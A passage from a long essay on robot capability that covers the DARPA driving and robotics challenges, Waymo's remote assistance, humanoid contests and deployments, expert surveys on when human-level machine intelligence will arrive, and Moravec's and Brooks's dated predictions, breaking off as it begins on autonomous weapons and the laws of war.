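DARPA held the race again on 8 October 2005, over a different desert route of 132 miles and with a prize of $2 million. This time five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, won in just under 6 hours 54 minutes. According to Watzman's account for Carnegie Mellon, Sandstorm finished second, nineteen months after it had failed at mile 7.4.

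The most important changes were in software. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could get through the course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006, *Stanley*). One difficulty was seeing far enough ahead. Stanley's lasers measured the ground accurately, but only to about 25 metres. At 40 miles an hour a car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, and on dirt it would probably need longer to stop. The camera could see much further, but its images alone did not show which patches of colour were safe to drive on.

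The team used the lasers to train the camera system. Ten times a second, the software learned the colour and texture of a patch of ground just ahead that the lasers had found to be clear, then looked for similar ground in the rest of the picture. If the track changed from grey gravel to yellow sand, the software soon learned the new colour. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, says in a later article, *Toward Robotic Cars*, that this extended the car's view by up to 200 metres and was essential for driving safely at almost 40 miles an hour.

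Stanley therefore learned from examples, as today's robots do, but nobody had to record or label them, because the car's lasers provided the correct labels as it drove. A robot learning to fold shirts has no comparable sensor to provide the correct action ten times a second.

Other changes made the car less likely to stop for no reason. The software calculated the probability that an apparent obstacle was real, allowing for errors in the car's estimate of its own position, and restarted any software component that crashed. Stanley also built maps of its surroundings from its lasers, camera and radar, and used these maps to plan its path. They were the kind of internal model Brooks had told roboticists to do without, and they worked at speed in a place the robot had never seen.

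The race was still much easier than a journey across a desert. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 points along the route, about one every 72 metres, with the width of the corridor and the speed limit for each stretch. If a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one, so no robot had to overtake a moving vehicle. Thrun and colleagues describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at high speed.

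In the 2007 Urban Challenge, eleven robots drove in a mock city in California among about three dozen conventional cars, and had to obey the state's traffic rules over a 60-mile course. Six finished, according to DARPA (2014), and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. Stanford's Junior, which came second, detected moving cars by comparing successive laser scans. A spot that was empty in one scan and occupied in the next probably contained something moving. If two cars permanently blocked a junction, Junior waited, then gradually relaxed its driving rules until it found a way round.

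DARPA again supplied a detailed map, and the city had no unexpected roadworks or newly moved lanes. Thrun wrote afterwards that such vehicles were "still far too unreliable for practical use". A rough comparison with human drivers shows how far they had to go. Americans were driving about 3 trillion miles a year and having nearly 6 million accidents, or one every 500,000 miles. The six finishers drove about 360 miles between them. Even if they had made no errors, the rule of thumb applied to Generalist's boxes would allow an error rate as high as one every 120 miles.

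### Driverless taxis

Google recruited Thrun and other veterans of the contests for the project that became Waymo. In 2020, sixteen years after the first race, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026.

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) repeats a report of that target by the news site Semafor, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the plans. The regulator's figures for California are firmer. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that the cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles. Those empty miles are a problem for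 Waymo's finances, but the cars still had to handle the same traffic while driving them.

People still help the cars from a distance. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) puts the number of remote staff on duty at about 70 at any time in February 2026, when the company had 3,000 cars and provided over 400,000 rides a week. From these figures one can work out an upper limit on the help. Seventy people on duty around the clock amount to

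70 × 168 hours = 11,760 hours a week

which is about 1 minute 45 seconds for each ride, even if the staff were never idle. The software must therefore do nearly all the driving. Remote staff answer the cars' questions but do not steer, and only a team in the United States that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Other staff work from the Philippines.

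An average of at most 105 seconds does not show how much the service depends on those seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, cars that had to wait for an answer blocked junctions. Junior had to get out of a deadlock without help, whereas a Waymo car can ask a person, which is probably safer but makes the car's own ability harder to judge. It would be most useful to know how often the cars ask for help and what they do if nobody answers. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned Waymo and six other companies about their remote staff. It found that practices varied widely and complained of a "stunning lack of transparency".

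### The 2015 Robotics Challenge

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, in which people could not safely enter the damaged buildings, DARPA organised a contest for robots that would have to open doors and use tools, whereas a car mostly has to avoid touching things. Pellerin (2015), in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, reports that 23 teams took part in the finals near Los Angeles in June 2015. Each robot had to carry its own power supply and had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, perform a surprise task, get past rubble or debris, and climb stairs.

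DARPA deliberately degraded the radio links, as a disaster might. The one link that always worked carried about 9,600 bits a second, so a 100-kilobyte photograph would take about 83 seconds to arrive. The New York Times' *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (2015) describes robots standing motionless for minutes while they waited for a better connection.

The slow link made it impractical to steer every movement remotely, so the robots worked under supervised autonomy, in which a person assigns tasks and can override the robot's choices. An operator looked at the robot's camera images and marked the valve. The robot's software often calculated the valve's exact position and size, then planned the steps and kept the robot balanced. The operator could correct a footstep before the robot took it.

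Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from many of the teams for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They found that no robot was either fully autonomous or fully teleoperated. None could follow an order such as "turn valve 204 anticlockwise", which would have required finding the valve on a map and choosing a suitable method from a collection. Most had one prepared plan for each task, because the teams knew in advance what kind of door handle and valve to expect.

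DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean institute KAIST, won by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes 28 seconds. IEEE Spectrum's *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge* explains that it could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees, so it walked only when it had to. Two American robots also completed every task. Ten of the 23 teams got more than half of the available points. At the 2013 trials, where robots had power cables and constant communication, only three of 16 did so, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*.

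But the contest became famous for its falls. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes one that fell while getting out of the car and then lost hydraulic fluid. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that fast movement caused any of the falls, after looking into a claim that one robot would have stayed upright if it had moved more slowly. Operator errors explained a large share of the problems. All of the top six teams made major ones, which led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task.

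Other failures came from very small differences between the contest and practice. Even the winning team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. Several teams had tested their software at length on copies of the course they had built, but software errors still caused falls. This supports Park's worry about rare failures, although most of these robots used conventionally engineered controllers rather than learned ones, so the problem is not limited to learning.

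No robot held the stair rail or steadied itself with a hand on a wall. A rail helps a person climb, but each extra point of contact changes the equations that a robot's software has to solve, so programmers avoided contact where they could. Some robots could also do little without their radio link. When Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP lost its connection while driving, it crashed the car, although Atkeson and colleagues think its team could easily have programmed it to stop.

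They conclude that no robot in the contest could have coped with the real Fukushima site. Among the robots that attempted every task, only two teams' would have got through both days without people physically rescuing them. Several of the researchers belonged to one of those teams. They add that although their field had produced many convincing videos, most robots did badly when researchers did not control the test.

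### Races, football and the AGIBOT challenge

Walking has improved much since then. In April 2025, the winner of a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing took about two hours and 40 minutes, accompanied by handlers and with battery changes along the way. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won the same race in a little over 50 minutes, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes. Fewer than half of the robots in the 2026 race navigated the course on their own, and people steered the rest by remote control.

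A fast time shows that engineers have made great progress with balance, motors and cooling. In 2015, motors in some robots' forearms overheated and shut down within the hour. A fast time also means Moravec's paradox now applies much better to hands than to legs. But it is not evidence of general intelligence, since motorcycles have been faster than human runners for over a century, and the robots ran on a closed road, along a known route, with nothing to pick up.

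Football demands more, because a player has to see the ball, deal with opponents and cooperate. The official goal of RoboCup, an annual contest that began in 1997, is for a team of fully autonomous humanoids to beat the human World Cup champions under normal rules by 2050. The 2026 contest had 55 humanoid teams and included a demonstration match with eleven robots on each side. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said in a conversation published by AIhub (2026) that the robots fall less than they used to and no longer need people to follow them around. He attributes this to better hardware and to controllers that learn to walk in simulation.

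Every year the robots also play against RoboCup's trustees. Biswas said that beating the robots used to be trivial for the trustees and was still not hard in 2026, only "less easy". The trustees are mostly academics, so the robots are a very long way from beating professional footballers, with 24 years left to do it. Progress may not be steady, however, because RoboCup plans to have only humanoid football from 2028, which will concentrate its teams on one problem.

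The AGIBOT World Challenge, held alongside the ICRA conference in Vienna in June 2026, tested how well robots use their hands. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026) says that 526 teams from 27 countries entered. In one of its two tracks, teams trained models on AGIBOT's recordings and tested them in AGIBOT's simulator. Finalists then ran their models on the company's G2 humanoid. The software had to understand a task, plan it and carry it out. In a separate supermarket contest, teams' programs controlled real robots over a network to find, pick up and deliver goods from shelves. Dropped objects and failed grasps were part of the test.

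The top three scores in the main track were 43.47, 35.66 and 33.19 points. The Robot Report gives no maximum, so the winning score cannot be read as a 43% success rate. The gap of almost eight points between first and second place suggests that the leading methods still differ a good deal in quality. Favourable conditions are harder to rule out than in DARPA's contests because AGIBOT sells the robot and designed the tests. However, programs controlled the robots without a human operator to mark the objects for them, a clear advance on 2015.

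### Humanoids in paid work

A robot can succeed in a contest with one good run, but a warehouse needs it to work every shift and cost less than the alternative. The humanoid business is still small. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Agility Robotics has deployed hundreds of its Digit robots, which pick up and carry goods in warehouses for customers including Amazon and the parts maker Schaeffler. According to Wood, in *Embodied AI steps out of the lab but scaling challenges remain*, the Chinese company Galbot said in May 2026 that it had more than 1,000 robots in shops, logistics centres and pharmacy chains. Both figures come from the companies themselves. Factories, by comparison, install about half a million conventional industrial robots a year.

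Many of the better-known humanoids are not yet in regular service. A 2026 wire report on NDTV describes the use of Boston Dynamics' Atlas at Hyundai and Hexagon's AEON at a BMW site as trials. Om Nalamasu of the equipment maker Applied Materials called 2025 a year of demonstrations and 2026 a year of pilots.

It is hard to say how many of these robots work without human control. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told reporters that most humanoids people see "are being teleoperated, or they've got very specific paths and chores". This is one supplier's impression, not a count, and it combines two different cases. A robot that repeats a fixed routine, like the driverless cart of 1954, has much autonomy but little intelligence. A teleoperated robot may seem intelligent, but the intelligence is the operator's. When 1X launched Neo, its humanoid for the home, in October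 2025, a person standing off to the side was steering it.

Teleoperation can also be a stage in development, because it produces training data. But a film or sales pitch that doesn't mention it can mislead customers. A remote-controlled robot loading a dishwasher shows that the arms and grippers are good enough for the job, but not whether the software is.

The people who build the robots mostly agree about their limits. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, thinks robots can feasibly move boxes in controlled surroundings, but that a robot butler is out of reach. Zhao Yuli of Galbot says its robots do well in known or partly organised places but struggle in unfamiliar ones. Xinrui Bi of AGIBOT says robots cannot yet run fully on their own at scale because there is not enough data. These companies sell robots and would gain from claiming more, so their caution is fairly convincing.

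Some of the harsher comments come from competitors. John Black of Brain Corp, which makes robots that clean floors and check shelves, said that robots using VLAs were "nowhere close" to the necessary level of safety, because even their builders cannot fully explain what the networks do. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, whose machines fold laundry in several San Francisco laundromats, compared two-legged humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched in the 1990s, long before the smartphone made the idea succeed. Both companies sell more specialised machines, but Biswas, who does research on humanoids, also thinks they are rarely the right solution today. He said that for moving an object, a robot on wheels is more stable and much easier to program.

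Cost is another obstacle. Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey estimates that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying a robot pays for the machine. The rest goes mostly to installation and equipment that protects people from the robot. A lighter humanoid could in theory avoid some of that expense, but only if its owner can trust it near people, so making robots more predictable would help more than making them cheaper.

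### Driving as a precedent

Driverless cars failed completely in the 2004 race, but the task proved possible within nineteen months, and sixteen years after the race they were a public service. The falls of 2015 are just as poor a guide to whether humanoids will ever be useful, and the half-marathon has already shown that their legs have improved. Atkeson and colleagues pointed out that cars had had three DARPA contests and humanoids only one, and they expected humanoids to improve dramatically with more.

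Sixteen years is a generous count, though, because DARPA had already funded an Autonomous Land Vehicle in the 1980s. Counting from that project, the job took about 35 years. The resulting machine also does only one task, in 13 metropolitan areas, with people on call.

Driving has advantages for automation that housework lacks. Governments had already built smooth roads, painted lines on them and written the rules. A car that can't interpret a situation can usually stop, as Second Thoughts points out, whereas a household robot that freezes might fall over or leave a pan on the stove. A driverless car can also treat almost every object as something to avoid, while a kitchen robot has to grasp objects, some of them soft, wet or breakable.

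If every chore needed as much separate work as driving did, a general-purpose robot would be a very long way off. The founders of today's robot companies are betting that chores will need less, because a network that has learned many tasks should need less training for the next. Toyota's blind comparison and the tests of π0.7 give them some support. But driving took longer to make reliable than to demonstrate, since six robots completed the urban course in 2007 and it took thirteen more years to make a car reliable enough to carry the public without a driver. Shared training may shorten the time to a robot's first success at a chore much more than the time needed to make it reliable, because frying an egg and bathing a child go wrong in different ways. Engineers would have to find and deal with the rare failures of each.

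## Surveys, conference votes and dated forecasts

Self-driving cars show how long one difficult task took to go from a contest to a public service. Machines with much broader abilities have no such history, so people who want to know when they might be built usually ask experts. Most surveys have questioned AI researchers, few of whom build robots. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, surveyed roboticists separately in early 2017.

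### Walsh's survey of roboticists

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) compared three groups. The 101 robotics experts were Fellows of the IEEE's robotics society and researchers with papers at the 2016 ICRA conference. The 200 AI experts had published at one of two leading AI conferences. The 548 non-experts were readers of the news site The Conversation who followed a link in an article about a program that had just beaten top human players at poker.

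Most of the questionnaire was about jobs. Respondents went through 70 occupations and judged which of them were at risk of automation within two decades. At the end, they gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). By Walsh's definition, a computer reaches this level when it is no worse than an ordinary person at most human professions. The median answers were:

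| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Nursing and plumbing are professions, so on a plain reading HLMI requires very capable robots as well as software. The survey gives little sign that roboticists, who see robots fail firsthand, are more doubtful than AI researchers. The two groups' medians for a 50% chance are four years apart, and the roboticists gave the earlier year for a 10% chance. The roboticists also considered slightly fewer of the 70 occupations to be at risk (29.0 on average, against 31.1 for the AI researchers), but that difference could be due to chance. The non-experts chose 36.5 on average.

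The years in the last column are approximate. Respondents could choose 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh interpolated between the nearest dates to find the median. For a 90% chance, both expert medians fall after 2100, so more than half of each group chose "after 2100" or "never". Walsh doesn't say what date he assigned to "after 2100", and the figures of 2118 and 2109 depend on it.

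The "never" option is also easy to misread. A roboticist who chose it for a 90% chance of HLMI thinks the chance will never get that high, but she might still put it at 50% by 2060. Only a "never" for the 10% chance comes close to claiming that no machine could do it in principle. Walsh does not report how many people chose "never" for any of the three probabilities.

The non-experts were not a representative sample of the public. About 85% had a degree, and all had just read an article about a machine's victory over people, which may have made early dates seem more plausible. But their median date for a 50% chance was more than twenty years earlier than that of either expert group, and the article seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

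### How many experts say "never"

Walsh took his definition of HLMI from a 2012–2013 survey that does report the "never" answers. That survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), received 170 replies from about 550 people in four groups, mostly AI researchers and philosophers. Asked when the chance of HLMI would reach a given level, two people (1.2%) answered "never" for 10%, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Almost nobody thought HLMI impossible by the strictest measure, which is answering "never" for even a 10% chance.

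The same questionnaire also contains a very different figure. One question listed research approaches that might contribute to HLMI, and about 18% of respondents, or some thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". At least 28 of them must nevertheless have given a year for a 10% chance of HLMI, since only two people refused to. Perhaps some of them meant that no single method would be enough. (Only 4% ticked robotics as a useful approach, though 35% ticked "embodied systems".)

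Other polls had higher proportions of "never" answers, but their questions were different. One was a vote among participants at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled senior researchers who were Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He wrote to 193 of them, and 80 replied.

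| Poll | What respondents gave a date for | "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41% of 123 |
| AI@50, 2006 | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 21% of 89 |
| AI@50, 2006 | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 14% of 110 |
| AAAI Fellows, 2016 | Machines are much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | 25% of 80 |
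| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 50% chance that machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 4% of 170 |

The three AI@50 questions went to the same audience on the same day, so the differences between the answers are mostly due to wording. Fewer people answered the question about architecture, but this cannot explain why the share saying "never" fell from 41% to 14%. If the 110 people who answered it were all among the earlier 123, then at least 37 of the original 50 "never" voters answered again, even if all 13 who dropped out had said "never". Only 15 people said "never" the second time, so at least 22 must have thought that scientists would one day know enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

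These answers are compatible. "Every other aspect" of intelligence might include feeling, humour or consciousness, so somebody who shares Sharkey's doubts about sentience could answer "never" and still expect machines that do almost any job. The AAAI Fellows were asked about an even higher standard, superintelligence, which goes far beyond human ability. A Fellow could expect robots as capable as people by 2050 and still answer "never". Another 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", which could include both people who expected superintelligence in the 2040s and people whose timescale, like Brooks's, is centuries.

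None of these polls sampled roboticists separately, so they can't show how many roboticists believe that human-level machines are impossible. They do suggest that only a small minority of AI researchers believe this, and that a claim such as "a quarter of experts say it will never happen" means little unless readers know what the experts were asked.

### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, found an even larger effect of wording. Its 2023 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition of HLMI than Walsh's. Their combined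 forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The forecast date for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. It should be about the same or earlier, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents asked about tasks may have thought of tasks that computers are good at, while those asked about occupations may have pictured a whole person, such as a surgeon or a plumber, and noticed how much the job involves. Nobody knows which answer is closer to what these researchers would say if they had to reconcile the two. A year earlier, the answers to the same questions were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the forecasts moved by 13 and 48 years.

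For the difference between physical and mental tasks, the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, is the most useful because some of its dates have passed. Its respondents gave median estimates for particular achievements, three of which were:

| Achievement | Median forecast from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | About 2028 |
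| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 |

The laundry forecast was too early. Robots now fold laundry for paying customers, but Rivière and Denain report that robots still work much more slowly than people. The running forecast looks slightly too late, since Honor's robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, although on a closed road. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

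The respondents therefore expected machines to match shop assistants at folding clothes almost thirty years before they matched the best young mathematicians. The mathematics came first, which is consistent with Moravec's paradox. The respondents were AI researchers, and probably few of them had spent much time getting robots to handle objects.

### The vote on humanoid workers

A much larger group of people who do work with robots voted on a debate motion at IROS, a major robotics conference, in China in October 2025. *Humanoids will soon replace most human workers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint in *Science Robotics* by Hesheng Wang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and eleven others, discusses the debate. According to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, an interview with Goldberg, who co-wrote the viewpoint, about 80% of some 3,000 attendees opposed the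 motion before the debate and 90% afterwards.

Accounts of the motion differ. The viewpoint's title uses the word "soon", whereas Nautilus gives the motion as whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. *¿Pueden los robots humanoides reemplazar a los humanos para 2050?*, an article in the Peruvian newspaper Gestión, describes speakers disagreeing about whether 25 years of progress would be enough, so the motion may have said "soon" and the speakers may have taken this to mean 2050. The difference matters to anyone using the vote as a forecast, because a roboticist who took "soon" to mean ten years could reject that motion but accept one that said 2050.

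On either wording, the vote was not about whether intelligent robots are possible. Someone who expects them in 2065, the median year for a 50% chance among the roboticists Walsh surveyed, would have had to vote against the motion. So would someone who expects wheeled robots to do the work, since the motion was about humanoids.

Several of the arguments had little to do with what robots can do. Andra Keay, who runs the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, argued that American unemployment had stayed roughly constant through the arrival of cars, computers and mobile phones, because each created new jobs. Goldberg thinks her argument did most to change the vote. It could persuade even someone who believed that humanoids would soon match human workers at everything. Another panellist said that a humanoid would cost more than a human worker's wages, especially in China. *I robot umanoidi non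 ci possono rubare, ancora, il lavoro*, in the Italian science magazine Galileo, reports arguments more closely related to intelligence. Yu Sun of the University of Toronto doubted that better sensors and learning would enable humanoids to understand complicated situations and make decisions in them. Yi Guo of the Stevens Institute of Technology said they would always lag behind people in emotion and creativity.

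Galileo presents the 90% figure as the view of researchers in general, but it comes from a vote taken after about an hour of debate. If the same people voted both times, half of the motion's original supporters changed sides. Such changes are common at debates like this. In *The future of robotics research*, Wang, Tang and colleagues describe debates at the 2019 and 2020 ICRA conferences in which some speakers argued against their own beliefs and still won over much of the audience. The first vote is therefore better evidence of what roboticists think. That vote was still heavily one-sided, and Gestión reports that most of the panel agreed that robots needed much more research before their hands could match human hands at delicate work.

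### Moravec's robot generations

Surveys record what people expect, but respondents seldom have to account for their expectations later. Moravec and Brooks both published predictions with dates, so readers can check them.

In his late-1990s book *Robot*, Moravec expected four generations of universal robots, ten years apart. The first would arrive around 2010 with about the computing power of a lizard's brain and run programs for simple chores. The second, around 2020, would match a mouse and learn from success and failure. The third, around 2030, would match a monkey and rehearse a task in a simulation of the world before attempting it. The fourth, around 2040, would match a human and be able to reason.

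Two of the four dates have passed, and Moravec was too optimistic about both. In 2010 no shop sold a robot that owners could program for almost any simple chore, and today's best candidates are still in trials or limited to a few jobs. In 2020 there was no general-purpose robot on the market that learned from experience. The first generation is at least sixteen years late, even though computing power has grown about as fast as he expected.

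He also expected the abilities to arrive in the order in which they had evolved, but they have not. Language models could converse, write programs and solve mathematical problems well before any robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. He did not expect these abilities until the fourth generation, so his date of 2040 looks too late for software without a body. The third generation's method has also partly arrived before the first generation's product, since the agents in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* already practise household tasks in a simulated copy of the house. The order matters more than the dates for predicting what comes next with his scheme, because a robot controlled by a language model may plan like a person but handle objects only as well as a much simpler machine.

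### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published three tables of predictions, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He dated the predictions "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050. The predictions most relevant to robots and AI stood as follows in mid-2026.

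| Prediction | Date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this, with people on call |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Very probably correct |
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | No city has done so |
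| The next big thing in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Not achieved, according to Brooks |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Laboratory no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No convincing demonstration |
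| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that gets around almost any US home | Laboratory no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well, but he had been a little too optimistic overall. In 2018, many readers had thought he was very pessimistic.

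His good record owes a lot to the form of the predictions. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it remains correct if the event happens centuries later or never. In 2018, for example, he said that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He scores the prediction as correct but also calls it "probably wildly optimistic". Moravec instead predicted that something would exist around a certain date, so counting correct predictions is not a fair way to compare the two men.

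Dexterous hands are the only ability of physical robots for which Brooks gave a latest date. He chose 2040 and added "I hope!". His latest dates for other technologies have done less well. He thought a conversational agent with long-term context would be in use in 2025, and now says he was too optimistic. That judgment may be too harsh, since several chatbots can look up past conversations, but he wants an agent that understands how a person's life goes on from day to day. He also says his 2031 date for an area reserved for driverless cars is "in grave danger".

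The driverless taxi is the clearest case of a forecast that was too pessimistic. A year before the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks noted that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, and that it had arrived eight years early. He did not count this as an error, because people help the cars remotely and he had meant taxis that need no such help. He believes the cars request help every few miles, though the companies do not publish the figure.

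His objection is reasonable, because companies at the time did promise cars that would drive themselves. But when Brooks revised his tables on 26 July 2026, he relaxed the standard for his prediction about 50 cities by counting services with remote operators. He then scored that prediction as correct eighteen months early, because Waymo could not plausibly expand to that many cities in time. He was right about the 50 cities by either standard, but he was right about the single city only by the strict one, and wrong by about eight years by the relaxed one. He has used whichever standard suited the prediction, although for the 50 cities he chose the one that made his prediction harder to get right.

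His confidence about the 50 cities may also be slightly too high. He assumed that Waymo would be in ten major cities at the end of 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in a year. Herger counted it in 13 metropolitan areas already on 1 September, and one area can contain several of the country's hundred biggest cities. The San Francisco Bay Area, for example, contains both San Francisco and San Jose. Still, Waymo's expansion has not been entirely smooth, as it withdrew its cars from motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

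Brooks was also generous to himself in counting language models as the next big thing beyond deep learning, since he explains in the same scorecard that they are very large deep neural networks. He did correctly predict that the key research paper had already appeared by 2018, and he admits that he had no idea what the new thing would be.

In the July revision, Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates, leaving 19 open. Two of the seven were about robots. He considered it safe to say that by the end of 2027 no robot would be delivering parcels into houses or giving elderly people several kinds of physical help, because he had seen no real progress towards either in over eight years. He now thinks his dates of 2030 and 2035 for a household robot you could buy may be too early. In his view, the homes in companies' films are sets with wide, clear paths and nobody in the way.

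His newest predictions run to the end of 2035 and will be harder to score. He says, for example, that the dexterity of humanoids may improve markedly by then and still be "pathetic". Without a test that a robot could pass or fail, such as one of Holson's fifteen challenges, he and the robot companies could look at the same robot hand in 2036 and both claim to have been right.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

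The results of expert surveys depend on who replies. Müller and Bostrom received replies from 65% of the people they approached at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a small field whose members think that building a machine with such intelligence is a sensible aim. They had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other. Only 10% of the members of the Greek AI association replied. The AGI group made up 42% of all respondents, and its median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, the same as the overall median. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050.

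Walsh expected this problem and looked for experts outside that field. He sent questionnaires to roboticists until he had at least 100 replies, but he does not say how many people did not reply. Those who think the question is silly were probably the least likely to respond.

Roboticists' careers could bias them towards caution. Nautilus' interviewer asked Goldberg whether the IROS audience might share a blind spot, since their careers depend on the public taking the field seriously without expecting so much that a backlash follows. Goldberg replied that they simply knew the machines' limits. Walsh's results give his answer some support. If roboticists' careers distorted their forecasts much, their dates would probably differ from those of AI researchers, and they hardly do. But both groups have seen funding collapse after inflated promises, so they could share the same bias. Walsh warned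 of another such collapse when he argued for more modest public expectations.

University researchers may have a further reason to doubt the current methods, since those who cannot afford the data stand to gain if data turn out to be insufficient. In May 2025 Brooks wrote that universities could no longer afford this kind of work because it requires paying people for thousands of hours of demonstrations.

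The commercial interests on the optimistic side are much larger. Brooks describes start-ups valued at billions of dollars before they had shipped a product, and such valuations depend on when investors expect the product to work. Fortune (2025) reports that more than 2,000 people attended that year's Humanoids Summit in California. The summit's founder, Modar Alaoui, a venture capitalist, says Silicon Valley had long considered robots a bad investment.

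Company forecasts have a poor record. Brooks has kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He applies his strict standard, and someone who accepted remote help might count one or two as correct. He also cites the head of a humanoid company who says its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, whereas Galbot, one of the larger suppliers, has at most a few thousand robots at work by its own count.

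Sceptics have products to sell as well. Robust AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, republished its co-founder's scorecard on its website as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026). A warehouse owner who reads there that humanoids will remain clumsy and unsafe for another decade has a reason to buy a wheeled robot now. Goldberg's company has a similar interest. The sceptics' interest is smaller, and it takes a different form. An executive who promises a household robot by 2030 can raise money years before anyone can check the claim, while Brooks and Goldberg have to sell robots that already work.

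## Whether a robot weapon could obey the laws of war

A machine could do one part of a soldier's job, judging whom it is lawful to attack, even if it fell well short of people at most professions. Roboticists have disagreed about this more sharply than about household robots. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the laws of war, or international humanitarian law, already apply to autonomous weapons. Three of the duties these laws impose seem to require judgement.

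Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, and related rules protect fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a smaller weapon, or calling off the attack if the situation changes.

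### How much judgement each duty requires

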